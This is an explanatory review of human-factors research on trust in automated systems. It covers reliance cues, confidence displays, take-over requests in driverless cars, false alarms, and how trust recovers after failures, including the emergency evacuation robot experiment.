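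In an online simulation, 116 people flew a drone along a road to check for potholes. At each point they could look at the picture themselves or let the drone's software decide. The software was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% of the time after a thunderstorm began. An indicator on the screen showed the software's reliability throughout. One group saw only this indicator, while each of the other groups also had one kind of cue.

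| Cue | Points checked by hand, good weather | Points checked by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The group with only the indicator did not significantly change its behaviour, even though the storm was visible and audible and the indicator had dropped. This seems to contradict McGuirl and Sarter, whose instructor pilots benefited from a display that was always on. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their participants saw the indicator but had not yet learned what it meant for the results, and that a longer experiment might have had a different outcome. The pilots had both expertise and more practice.

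Only the group shown the written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", checked significantly more points by hand during the storm than the group without a cue. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, but it was close to what we would expect from how often they checked by hand. During the storm, people were right about 86% of the time when they checked by hand, and the software was right half the time. Checking 22% of points by hand should therefore give about 58% correct overall, and checking 63% should give about 73%.

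The participants may not have been as overtrusting as the method assumed. They had 510 seconds to check 22 points. The experimenters estimated that each point took about 25 seconds by hand, including the flight to the next one, and 20 seconds with the software. Checking everything by hand would have taken about 550 seconds, so some reliance on the software was sensible even during the storm.

It is also unclear whether the message recalibrated anyone's trust, because it contained criticism of a choice and people may simply have obeyed it. Giving some participants the same message at random moments could have tested whether they did. If people follow it just as readily when the software is working well, the message changes their behaviour without improving their judgement.

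This method would be difficult to use in a car because it acts only after a person has relied on the system wrongly more than once. In the drone task, a mistake meant a missed pothole, but a driver who relies on a car in thick fog may crash the first time. Okamura and Yamada suggest that a car could infer reliance continuously, for example from a sensor that detects hands on the steering wheel. The car would still need an estimate of its own chance of success, which depends on the same monitor as a constant display does.

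*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes a method that tries to predict when a person is about to rely on software too much or too little. A learned model estimates how likely the person is to hand the next task to the software, with and without a confidence figure on the screen. The method compares each estimate with the software's chance of success. Suppose the software has a 20% chance of success, and the model estimates a 70% chance that the person will hand over the task without the figure and a 30% chance with it. The method shows the figure because doing so narrows the gap from 50 percentage points to 10. If the software has a 90% chance of success and the person is already 88% likely to hand over the task without the figure, the method can leave it out.

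The experimenters tested this method with 52 people, who could read distorted characters like those websites use to block automated programs, or leave them to software that was right about half the time. People chose when to use the software about as well when the method left out some of the figures. In a comparison group, which had figures omitted at random, choices got worse as more were removed. However, that group came from an earlier round of data collection, so the experimenters did not randomly assign people to the two conditions. The model also needs a record of many earlier choices by people using the same software, which is easier to collect for short puzzles than for rare failures on the road.

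In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to influence users' trust, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) distinguish "telling" assurances, which are the same for every user, from "tutoring" assurances, which adapt to a user's characteristics and experience and help them learn over time. A method that responds to each person's choices is a step towards tutoring, but only if the person can eventually do without it. Neither experiment tested how people behaved after the cues stopped.

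### Robots that give their chance of success

A robot could show its estimated chance of success before it starts a task, so that a person can decide whether to send it. A delivery robot might show 95% when it sets out on a dry morning, then 50% when wet snow covers its lidar, early enough for someone to call it back. For the estimate to be useful, about half the trips on which the robot shows 50% should succeed.

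The character-reading software in Fukuchi and Yamada's experiment did something similar by showing its confidence before each choice. Users made worse choices when some of the confidence figures were omitted at random, which suggests that the figures helped. In a pilot study, they had also tried showing an estimated chance of success, but the confidence figure calibrated people's reliance better. Fukuchi and Yamada think this was because most of the estimated chances were close to 0 or 100%, while the confidence figures were more spread out. People may therefore find a number easier to use when it isn't a literal chance of success.

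Results for physical robots are less encouraging. Luo and colleagues describe two online studies by Cumbal and colleagues (2025) in which displaying confidence made delivery robots more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures. Participants also disagreed about whether the display was useful. In an experiment by Schömbs and colleagues, people made decisions with a robot arm that expressed its confidence either openly or through its movements. They trusted it highly in both cases and at every level of confidence. If the robot's signals were accurate, people trusted it too much when its confidence was low. Luo and colleagues suggest that people may respond less to uncertainty when little is at stake.

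### Cars that show pedestrians their confidence

Luo and colleagues studied a higher-stakes situation, in which a pedestrian decides whether to step in front of a driverless car. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 26 people tried to cross a street at night with no traffic lights or marked crossing. Each encountered four versions of the car. In two, a screen on the front read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%, and the car braked steadily. In the other two, the car showed no confidence figure but slowed, sped up and slowed again, more erratically when its confidence was supposed to be low. Every version stopped and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road.

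People trusted the car more and felt safer when it showed its confidence as a percentage than when it expressed it through uneven braking. They also trusted it more and felt safer when its confidence was high. Luo and colleagues conclude that explicitly displaying confidence increases trust and perceived safety. But every version expressed confidence in some way, so the experiment can't show whether the percentage was better than the green crossing alone. Uneven braking could also unsettle pedestrians for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, and some participants thought the car had a fault or had changed its mind.

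The experiment did not test calibration either, because the car always stopped, so crossing was no more dangerous at 20% than at 90%. The percentage was meant to show how sure the car was about the pedestrian and its decision to give way, but the pedestrian needs to know whether the car will stop. A cautious car may stop because it is only 20% sure whether someone wants to cross, so the low figure could discourage people from crossing when it is safe.

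Interviews after the experiment suggest that the display needs explaining. Four people thought the percentage was the car's battery level, and one at first took the display for an advertisement. Twelve said that information about uncertainty made them feel safer, while ten felt less safe. One participant would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, but another considered even 95% unsafe. A driver can learn what a display means over months of owning the car, but a pedestrian may see several carmakers' displays on the same street.

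### The effort of watching a display

Kunze and colleagues found that drivers took over more safely with the heartbeat, but these drivers also reported significantly more effort and particularly disliked having to keep checking it. They completed fewer searches on the tablet, even when the fog had cleared and the heart was beating at its slowest. Some of this is because they were paying attention to the road, but the heartbeat itself took up about 12% of their gaze before the take-over request. That is 1.2 seconds in every ten, during which a car at 70 mph travels nearly 40 metres. Kunze and colleagues also cite research in which people who watched an uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it.

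In his thesis, Kunze ran another simulator experiment comparing the heartbeat display with a peripheral display, which people can read from the corner of their eye. The peripheral display reduced both the number of glances and the effort drivers reported, and it kept the benefits for trust and driving.

A confidence value can also slow people down when they need to act. *Can you rely on me* describes a simulator study with 49 participants in which an automated car could not predict with confidence what a pedestrian would do. Participants could help by entering their own decision to stop or drive on, and they took longer to do so when the car showed its intended decision with a confidence value. They may have spent the extra time comparing the car's decision with their own, which could improve the final decision but leaves less time to carry it out.

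### When the display is wrong

A display that shows high confidence just before a failure may be worse than no display, because it gives the driver a reason to look away. Suppose drivers without a display notice 60% of the occasions when the car's sensing is impaired, while drivers with one notice 95% of the impairments it shows but only 20% of those it misses. If the display shows 95% of impairments, drivers notice about 91% of the total (0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 20%). If it shows only half, they notice 57.5%, slightly fewer than without it. Under these assumptions, the display helps only if it shows more than about 53% of impairments.

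An average can hide the conditions in which the display does harm. A monitor trained mostly on fog might detect nearly all fog but only 10% of heavy smoke. In smoke, the same drivers would notice 27.5% of the impairments, less than half as many as without the display. The display in the heartbeat experiment always matched the fog, so the safer take-overs show what an accurate display can do.

Sarter and colleagues directly tested the effect of wrong information, using another decision aid for pilots in icing. Compared with having no aid, accurate information helped pilots handle the ice, but inaccurate information made them handle it worse. The harm was greatest in icing conditions unfamiliar to the pilots. This is a serious problem when conditions are abnormal, because a learned monitor is also more likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

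The harm also depended on the type of display. A status display shows the condition, such as where the ice is, and a command display shows what the pilot should do about it. Wrong commands were especially harmful, so Sarter and colleagues recommend status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. For a car in low sun, this would favour "front camera dazzled" over "safe to continue". A driver can check the camera message against the view through the windscreen, but "safe to continue" gives them nothing specific to check.

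## What makes a warning or a request to take over work?

A take-over request sets the moment when the driver should step in, whereas an uncertainty display leaves that decision to the driver. When the request comes, the driver may have been reading for ten minutes. To regain safe control, the driver must notice the alert, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do and act.

### From the alert to safe control

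*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on how long drivers take to resume control. It measures take-over time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. It cites an analysis of 520 take-overs in which the average time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

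How quickly drivers notice a warning or request depends partly on the type of signal. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, drivers watching a video took control 2.42 seconds after a purely visual request and 1.88 seconds after one that also vibrated. Removing a chime, as Tesla did with its degradation alert, could therefore make drivers slower to notice the alert.

Drivers respond sooner to a take-over request if they are already looking at the road. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Flannagan, in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, found that drivers' responses were more closely related to where they were looking when the request came than to how many requests they had already experienced. The order of the drivers' actions also varied, so the five steps can overlap. All the drivers switched off the automation within 10 seconds.

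People take longer to understand a situation when there is more to take in. Körber and colleagues found that young drivers with no other task took over after 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more notice. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, they took over after 2.10 seconds with five seconds' notice and 2.89 seconds with seven. A quick response may therefore mean that the driver skipped some checks. Liang and colleagues say that drivers with little time also tend to overreact.

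Drivers still need time to regain control after their first input. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, cite research in which drivers took about 10 seconds to respond and another 25 to 30 seconds to regain stable control. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road as much as in normal manual driving.

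### Seven seconds at 100 km/h

Researchers often give drivers seven seconds' notice to take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" when it was seven seconds from a collision ahead.

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres a second, so an obstacle seven seconds away is 194 metres ahead. Stopping with hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 48 metres. If the car doesn't slow down by itself, the driver must start braking within 5.3 seconds of the request to take over.

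The table compares a driver who brakes after the average 2.7 seconds with one who takes 5.1 seconds. The second figure comes from a test-track study described in *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) by DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company. Drivers in the study took that long on average just to get their hands on the wheel.

| Notice | Distance to obstacle | Latest time to start braking | Braking needed after 2.7 seconds | Braking needed after 5.1 seconds |
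|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 111 metres | 2.3 seconds | Too late to stop | Has already hit the obstacle |
| 7 seconds | 194 metres | 5.3 seconds | 3.2 m/s² | 7.3 m/s² |
| 10 seconds | 278 metres | 8.3 seconds | 1.9 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |

With seven seconds' notice, the average driver can stop by braking firmly. A driver who reacts more slowly has to brake almost as hard as the car can, which is dangerous if another car is following closely.

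A designer who plans for the average driver will also fail many others, because some people take much longer to respond. In a study by Li and colleagues, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. A driver one standard deviation slower than average would respond after 5.4 seconds, just too late in this example. The situation was not urgent, though, so some of them could probably have responded faster.

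Poor visibility can also shorten the warning. Suppose fog halves the distance at which the car detects the obstacle, to 97 metres. At 100 km/h that leaves 3.5 seconds, and the average driver can no longer stop in time. If the car has already slowed to 60 km/h because of the fog, the driver has 5.8 seconds and can still stop by braking within 4.8 seconds of the request. Slowing down early can therefore help the driver more than a louder alert.

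### Six seconds' notice or a continuous display

In the University of Toronto master's thesis *Human Automation Coordination*, Hopkins (2019) compared a take-over request with a continuous reliability display. Thirty-six people aged 25 to 30 drove a simulated Level 2 car at 50 mph and could match phrases on a tablet while driving. Hopkins first taught them the system's limits, quizzed them, and let them practise with both kinds of failure used in the experiment.

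In the predictable failure, the car reached an intersection and followed the edge of the road into a turning lane instead of going straight. Drivers had learned that intersections could confuse the lane-keeping system, and they could see this one coming. In the unpredictable failure, the car veered right on a straight road for no visible reason.

Without a display, drivers put their hands on the wheel 1.85 seconds sooner for the predictable failure, so knowing the limits seems to have made them readier to act. It doesn't seem to have persuaded them to act early, since in both cases most took over only after the car went wrong. Their steering afterwards was less steady in the predictable failure.

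Each person also drove with one of the two displays. For 19 people, a beep sounded and an orange symbol appeared six seconds before the failure. The other 17 saw the seven-bar display that Helldin and colleagues had used in simulated snow. The bars fell step by step, reaching the fifth level 26 seconds before the failure. Six seconds before the failure, they dropped below a marked threshold and the same beep sounded.

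| Display | Hands on wheel before predictable failure | Took over before it | Hands on wheel before unpredictable failure | Took over before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (request group) | 21% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Take-over request | 95% | 37% | 100% | 41% |
| None (bars group) | 47% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Seven bars | 100% | 94% | 94% | 82% |

On average, people put their hands on the wheel two to three seconds after the request's beep, but they didn't switch off the lane keeping until about 5.4 seconds after it, and most waited until the failure happened. They may have wanted to see what was wrong before acting. The request still reduced the time cars spent outside their lane after an unpredictable failure by about 1.6 seconds, and the bars reduced it by about the same amount.

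People took over earlier with the bars, but Hopkins acknowledges that the comparison was unfair. Every fall in the bars led to a failure, so the bars were a much longer warning that was never wrong. Hopkins also told the bars group that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, and everyone drove the same roads twice. A fairer test would include bars that fall and then recover without a failure. Drivers who had seen this several times might wait for the beep too.

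### Silent and explicit failures

In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) studied what people do when a failure comes without a request to take over. Thirty-seven people completed the experiment, in which they did a word search while a simulated Level 3 car overtook other vehicles. In the silent failure, the turn signals did not come on. In the explicit failure, a ransomware message appeared on the car's screen, addressed the participant by name and demanded £200. The automation kept driving normally in both cases.

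Six people took over after the silent failure and nine after the explicit one. The paper's abstract presents this as a difference, but it was not statistically significant. The effect on the word search was clearer, with 32 people resuming it after the silent failure and 24 after the explicit one (p = 0.017). One person took over after seeing the ransomware and crashed about four seconds after it appeared.

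A single crash is weak evidence, and an extortion demand differs from missing turn signals in more than how obvious it is. But the car was still driving safely when the person who crashed took over. An alarming message that doesn't make clear whether the car can still drive may therefore lead to a take-over that is riskier than the failure.

DEKRA's study with the Technical University of Dresden shows how badly people can cope when a silent failure affects the driving. Forty-nine people sat behind the wheel of a car that they believed was driving itself around a test track. A safety driver behind a partition in the passenger seat was actually steering it with a joystick. Participants could read or answer emails, as Level 3 permits. Each first received a take-over request, either unexplained or with the message "sensor malfunction". A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming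 lane without any warning.

None of them took over safely and in time. Six took over slightly late, when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane, and 40 took over too late or did not react. Everyone had learned from the earlier request that the system could fail, so general awareness of its fallibility was not enough to produce a safe and timely takeover.

Drivers did much better in a simulator experiment reported in *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Forty-eight people each supervised a Level 2 car through six silent failures, such as the car not detecting a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. About 86% of the analysed take-overs succeeded. These drivers were responsible for watching the road and had practised a silent failure beforehand, which may explain much of the difference from DEKRA's result.

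Wang and colleagues also tested whether information on the windscreen would help. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. If the car missed a pedestrian, the only clues were a missing box or a path that ran straight through the person. Compared with no display, showing the path raised trust by about 16 points and showing both raised it by about 21, on a scale where ratings ran from 0 to 91. But the type of display had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over successfully. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

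### False alarms and misses

Two monitors can make the same number of errors and leave users with opposite habits. If one gives many false alarms but almost never misses a problem, its users learn that alerts are usually false, so they respond slowly or not at all. They also learn that silence almost always means there is no problem, so they can reasonably look away when no alert sounds.

Suppose the other monitor rarely gives a false alarm but misses many problems. Its users have good reason to respond to every alert immediately, but they also need to watch the road when there is no alert. They will keep watching only if they know that the monitor misses problems, and they may not learn this from experience for months.

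In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez (2006) had participants steer a simulated agricultural vehicle while an imperfect aid warned them of collisions. How they relied on the aid depended on whether it tended to give false alarms or miss hazards, and on whether an alarm was sounding at the time. They trusted it less when its errors were more recent. Older adults also adjusted to the aid's characteristics, but took longer.

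DEKRA's results offer little support for the idea that a single false alarm greatly reduces trust, although false alarms might be expected to do more damage than misses because every false alarm interrupts someone, while many misses have no consequences and go unnoticed. People who received the unexplained request did not lose significantly more trust than those who saw "sensor malfunction". They also became more watchful, raising the share of time they spent monitoring the drive from 35% to about 44%. After the silent drift, that share rose to 54%.

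However, the drift always came after the request, so the experiment cannot show which kind of error has the larger effect. It also cannot show how drivers would react to their twentieth false alarm. The monitor in the earlier example, whose warnings were mostly false, would give an owner that many within a few weeks of regular driving.

### Graded alarms

A yes-or-no alarm treats weak and strong evidence alike. A likelihood alarm instead has several levels that show how probable a problem is. The earlier monitor gave 1,094 warnings in 100,000 minutes of driving, of which 95 were true. If it showed a red warning above its highest threshold and an amber one for weaker evidence, the same warnings would divide as follows:

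| Warning | Number | True | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| Amber | 1,024 | 35 | 3% |

The monitor is no more accurate than before, but the driver can now glance up for amber and take over for red. But more than a third of the true warnings are amber, and drivers will miss those if they learn to ignore that colour. Ignoring amber can also delay the driver's response. In the earlier example of gradually building glare, a red warning would have come only after the camera had lost the vehicle ahead.

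Hopkins's seven bars worked somewhat like a likelihood alarm, and they got people to take over earlier than a single request did. But because a failure followed every fall in the bars, drivers never had to learn how seriously to take a weak warning.

Some cars grade their takeover requests by urgency instead of probability. Bazilinskyy and colleagues loosely based their display on the Level 3 systems sold by Mercedes-Benz and BMW, using orange for non-urgent requests and red for urgent ones. When the car approached a tunnel, the request started orange and turned red if the driver did not respond. If a carmaker uses the same orange for a tunnel 30 seconds ahead, which is certain but not urgent, and a possible obstacle in glare, which is uncertain and may be very urgent, drivers can't tell whether they have plenty of time or whether the car is unsure.

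### What the alert should say

A request can contain only the instruction to take over, or it can also include the cause or the action needed. The instruction alone is shortest, but the driver then has to look for the reason. Matsuo and colleagues give the example of a car that issues a request because of a sharp curve when there is also thin fog. A driver who blames the fog might brake or hesitate when the car needs steering.

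Naming the cause in a warning seems to help. Matsuo and colleagues describe an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after hearing "crosswalk ahead" than after "take over control". They also did better with "crosswalk ahead" than with "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians". The longer message may have taken too long, or drivers may have already known what to look for at a crosswalk.

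Experienced drivers also want to know the reason for a request to take over. Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight professional driving assessors in real traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back of a car, at a dummy steering wheel, while a hidden driver simulated the automation. They thought aloud as they used the system, and one of the five themes in their comments was the need to understand why a request had come. They also kept watching the road when the system allowed them not to. Ordinary drivers might care less about causes and watch the road less. The crew of Air France 447, however, also lacked an explanation. They heard a loud alarm but got no message that the computers had rejected the airspeeds.

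A warning that names the action could save the driver a decision, but the instruction has to be right. Wrong commands harmed pilots' performance most in Sarter and colleagues' icing experiment, and a car with a dazzled camera may be unable to determine whether braking or steering is safer. "Slow down" is an easier instruction to get right in thick fog. A car travelling at 80 km/h needs 31 metres to stop under hard braking, so if visibility is 40 metres, the driver has only 0.4 seconds to react to a stationary vehicle. Taking over without slowing down would not make the car safe, so "thick fog, slow down" may be better than "thick fog, take over".

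Matsuo and colleagues tested how much to tell drivers about requests to take over in fog and curves. They put 45 people aged 22 to 28 in a simulated Level 3 car that could not drive itself in visibility below 40 metres or in curves with a radius below 230 metres. The car played a spoken request ten seconds before reaching either limit. One group heard only "Take over!", and another heard the cause first, as in "Thick fog, take over!" A third group also heard the cause, and then heard a ten-second explanation after they switched the automation back on. The explanation for fog was that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility is below 40 metres.

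The third group understood the system's limits better. When the car later reached a limit without requesting a take-over, most of this group took over anyway, and the group had fewer collisions than the others. A well-designed request can therefore also prepare people for times when the monitor misses a problem. The timing of the explanation matters too, because ten seconds of speech before the take-over would have used up all the notice the driver had.

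At 80 km/h, a car travels 222 metres in ten seconds, so the simulated car needed information about the thick fog well before entering it. Real cars may not have that information so early. A camera that detects fog only when its picture deteriorates would give less notice, unless the fog thickened slowly or the car also received data from a weather service or other vehicles.

### Warning early and often, or rarely

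The main argument for early warnings is that people need time to take over. Liang and colleagues propose setting the notice equal to the driver's predicted take-over time plus a buffer. They compared the notice recommended in several studies with the take-over times measured there, and found an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, nearly nine seconds in total. A monitor can seldom predict a problem with certainty that far ahead, so earlier warnings will usually include more false ones.

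Liang and colleagues report that the safety benefit of giving drivers more notice levels off, and that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it.

How much harm false alarms do depends on how many people stop responding to warnings. Raising the earlier monitor's threshold made false warnings much rarer but reduced the impaired minutes it caught from 95 in 100 to 81. If drivers responded to 95% of warnings at the higher threshold, they would act in about 77 of the 100 impaired minutes. At the lower threshold, they would act in more of those minutes only if they responded to more than 81% of warnings, even though about nine in ten of those warnings are false.

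Drivers of a Level 2 car might not respond to alerts that often, but they should already be watching the road, so it is reasonable to argue for fewer, more certain alerts, provided that drivers know what the monitor tends to miss. At Level 3, a missed warning is much more dangerous, as DEKRA's silent drift showed, so carmakers should accept more false alarms. They can limit the disruption by having the car slow down on weak evidence and issue a take-over request only when the evidence is strong or time is running out.

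The amount of notice could also vary with the driver. Someone who is looking at the road with their hands near the wheel needs less than someone answering an email. Liang and colleagues list cameras that track drivers' attention among the sensors a car could use to predict how much notice a driver needs. They note that these cameras are sensitive to lighting and to anything that blocks their view, a weakness Tesla's cabin camera shares.

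## What happens to trust after a failure, and do explanations help?

After a failure, people have to decide how much to rely on the system. A driver whose car swerved in the morning might watch it closely on the way home, or might go back to answering emails while it drives. An apology or explanation can influence that choice, but it can also reassure the driver even if nobody has repaired the car.

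### Trust before and after a swerve

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) measured drivers' trust often enough to trace it through a failure. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving each took three drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car. They could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety, and nobody told them the system's limits. The experimenters asked drivers over an intercom eight times per drive to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7.

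The first drive was sunny and the car worked well. In the second, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed half their pay depended on how the drive went.

| | Sunny drive | Rainy drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Drivers clearly adjusted their behaviour as well as their ratings. But the rain, the drifting and the threat to their pay all occurred together, and everyone took the sunny drive first, so the experiment can't show which of these they were reacting to.

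In the third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. Half the drivers experienced this near the start and half near the end. Trust fell immediately, by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.629). However, each group had only about 20 people, so a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction would also fit the data.

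Earlier researchers disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues think this is because they measured trust differently. A questionnaire at the end of a session makes late failures look worse, because they are fresh in people's minds. Adding up ratings from the whole session makes early failures look worse, because more of the ratings fall in the period when trust is still recovering.

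Ebinger and colleagues tracked trust in the 20 drivers whose car failed early. Trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it eventually recovered fully. These drivers watched the road more after the first swerve, then went back to the tablet. By the end of the drive, they were watching the road about as much as at the start.

### Is full recovery good calibration?

Ebinger and colleagues see these changes as a sign of good calibration, because trust followed the car's performance over time. They suggest helping drivers readjust after a failure, since a driver who stays wary loses the benefits of automation for a while. That makes sense if the cause has gone away, such as when the road turns away from low sun. But if the cause is a loose sensor, the car is still just as likely to swerve after the driver's trust has recovered.

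The drivers had no way to tell whether the fault had gone or remained, and the rest of the drive gave them only weak evidence. After the second swerve, the car drove normally for about 24 km. If a lasting fault made it swerve at random, twice every 33 km on average, it would still have a 24% chance of covering 24 km without a swerve. A driver who at first thought it equally likely that the fault had gone or remained should therefore still see about a 19% chance that it remained, which is a good reason to keep watching the road on a motorway.

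The recovery may also have been less complete than it looks. Trust tends to rise as people use a system, so drivers whose trust had returned to its earlier level might have trusted the car more if it had never swerved. Nobody took the third drive without a failure, so there is no group to compare them with. The experimenters also told participants that each drive used a different version of the system, which gave them a reason to disregard what they had learned on earlier drives.

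People can quickly stop checking a system that seems to work. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week trip. Each day they could either go on a safari or make a dull drive to check that the cat had eaten. As the robot kept working, trust rose rapidly and people checked less. In the fourth week the robot failed three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner went on safari all three days. Demonstrations of the robot's skills and other people's reports had little lasting influence compared with the participants' own experience. A driver whose car has swerved once may likewise give the swerve little weight after a month without problems.

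Lee and Moray (1992) studied temporary and lasting faults in a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. A pump failed in a single trial on one day and in every trial on another, according to *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024). Lee and Moray modelled trust in each trial as the sum of a share of the trust from the previous trial, the plant's performance in the current and previous trials, the effect of any fault in those two trials, and random variation.

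In a simplified version of such a model, with invented numbers, each trial with a fault removes one point of trust, and 60% of any earlier loss carries over to the next trial.

| Trust lost by trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fails once | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pump fails every time | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Passing and lasting faults reduce trust by the same amount after the first trial, when an operator can't yet know which kind of fault it is. Trust then gradually returns to its starting level if the fault passes, but the loss levels off at 2.5 points if the fault lasts. The model has no term for whether anyone has repaired the pump, so trust would recover in the same way after a repair as after a lucky run with a pump that was about to fail again.

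Lee and Moray told participants to judge the plant partly by how predictable and dependable it was, which may also have made trust follow performance more closely than it otherwise would have. Dekarske and colleagues think this instruction may have encouraged people to disregard outside causes.

### Which failures cost most, and how far distrust spreads

Some failures may reduce trust more than others because of what people infer from them. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian in thick fog, the driver might not have seen the pedestrian either. If it fails to detect one in broad daylight, the driver may conclude that a machine that fails at something so easy can't be relied on for anything difficult. That conclusion would be sound for a human driver but is less sound for a car, which may be dazzled in a scene that a person sees clearly and yet react to a braking vehicle faster than any person.

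The kind of mistake can also affect trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites results in which errors of logic often damaged trust in robots more than other failures did. A failure that nobody notices does not reduce trust. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner rejected several possible failures for a guide robot in a virtual maze because people could not tell that the robot had failed. Some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except the exit. Others did not understand that a robot stuck against a wall was colliding with it.

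Distrust can also spread from the part that failed to the rest of the system. Ullrich and colleagues describe people who use a technology in conditions it wasn't built for, have a bad experience, and decide that it is useless. The researchers think the same mistake leads to overtrust, when people assume that a system that works in one situation will work in another.

Whether distrust should spread from one feature to another depends on which components they share. If a car's lane keeping fails because low sun dazzles the front camera, the driver should also doubt any automatic braking that uses the same camera, but has no reason to doubt a parking aid that uses ultrasonic sensors in the rear bumper. Few drivers know which features share a sensor, so a driver may distrust the parking aid and keep trusting the automatic braking. A message that names the camera and lists the features that depend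 on it would help drivers judge which features to doubt.

Dekarske and colleagues' own experiment gives some indirect evidence that trust carries over. Eighty people searched a grid for odd-looking circles alongside software helpers of three colours, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles they found. For people who met helpers of different ability in quick succession, a model that took account of earlier trials predicted trust better than one based only on the current trial. Experience with one helper may therefore have affected trust in the next, although ratings could also have drifted over the session for other reasons, such as boredom.

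### The emergency robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes a well-known experiment that found no loss of reliance after a robot failed. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them students, each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which for some volunteers first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

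While the volunteers were reading in the conference room, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, with its arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the marked doorway they had used to enter.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The other volunteers took part in exploratory variations. In one, the robot had stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it, and three used the marked exit.

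The striking result comes from 13 people in the main experiment who all followed the robot after seeing it fail. Even if a fifth of all people would refuse to follow such a robot, 13 people in a row would follow it about 5% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that most people in this situation follow the robot, but it can't show that a failure makes no difference.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* also quotes them as saying that participants seemed to believe in the robot's stated purpose even after it failed. Ullrich and colleagues add that people in danger may want to share responsibility for a bad outcome, even with a robot.

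The participants may also have had better reasons for following the robot than these explanations suggest. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting could still have the right fire exit in its map. The participants also knew they were in an experiment. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that this makes it difficult to stage a convincing emergency. A person who doubts that the fire is real sees little risk in following the robot.

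Simulations had given a different result. In the maze experiments by Robinette and colleagues, people chose whether to use a robot guide in each of two rounds. When the robot took a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit, self-reported trust dropped by 53%. Trust correlated strongly with the choice to use the robot (0.745), whereas Patton found an average correlation of 0.15 across many studies of automation. The correlation may be higher partly because participants were asked whether they had trusted the robot when they made that choice.

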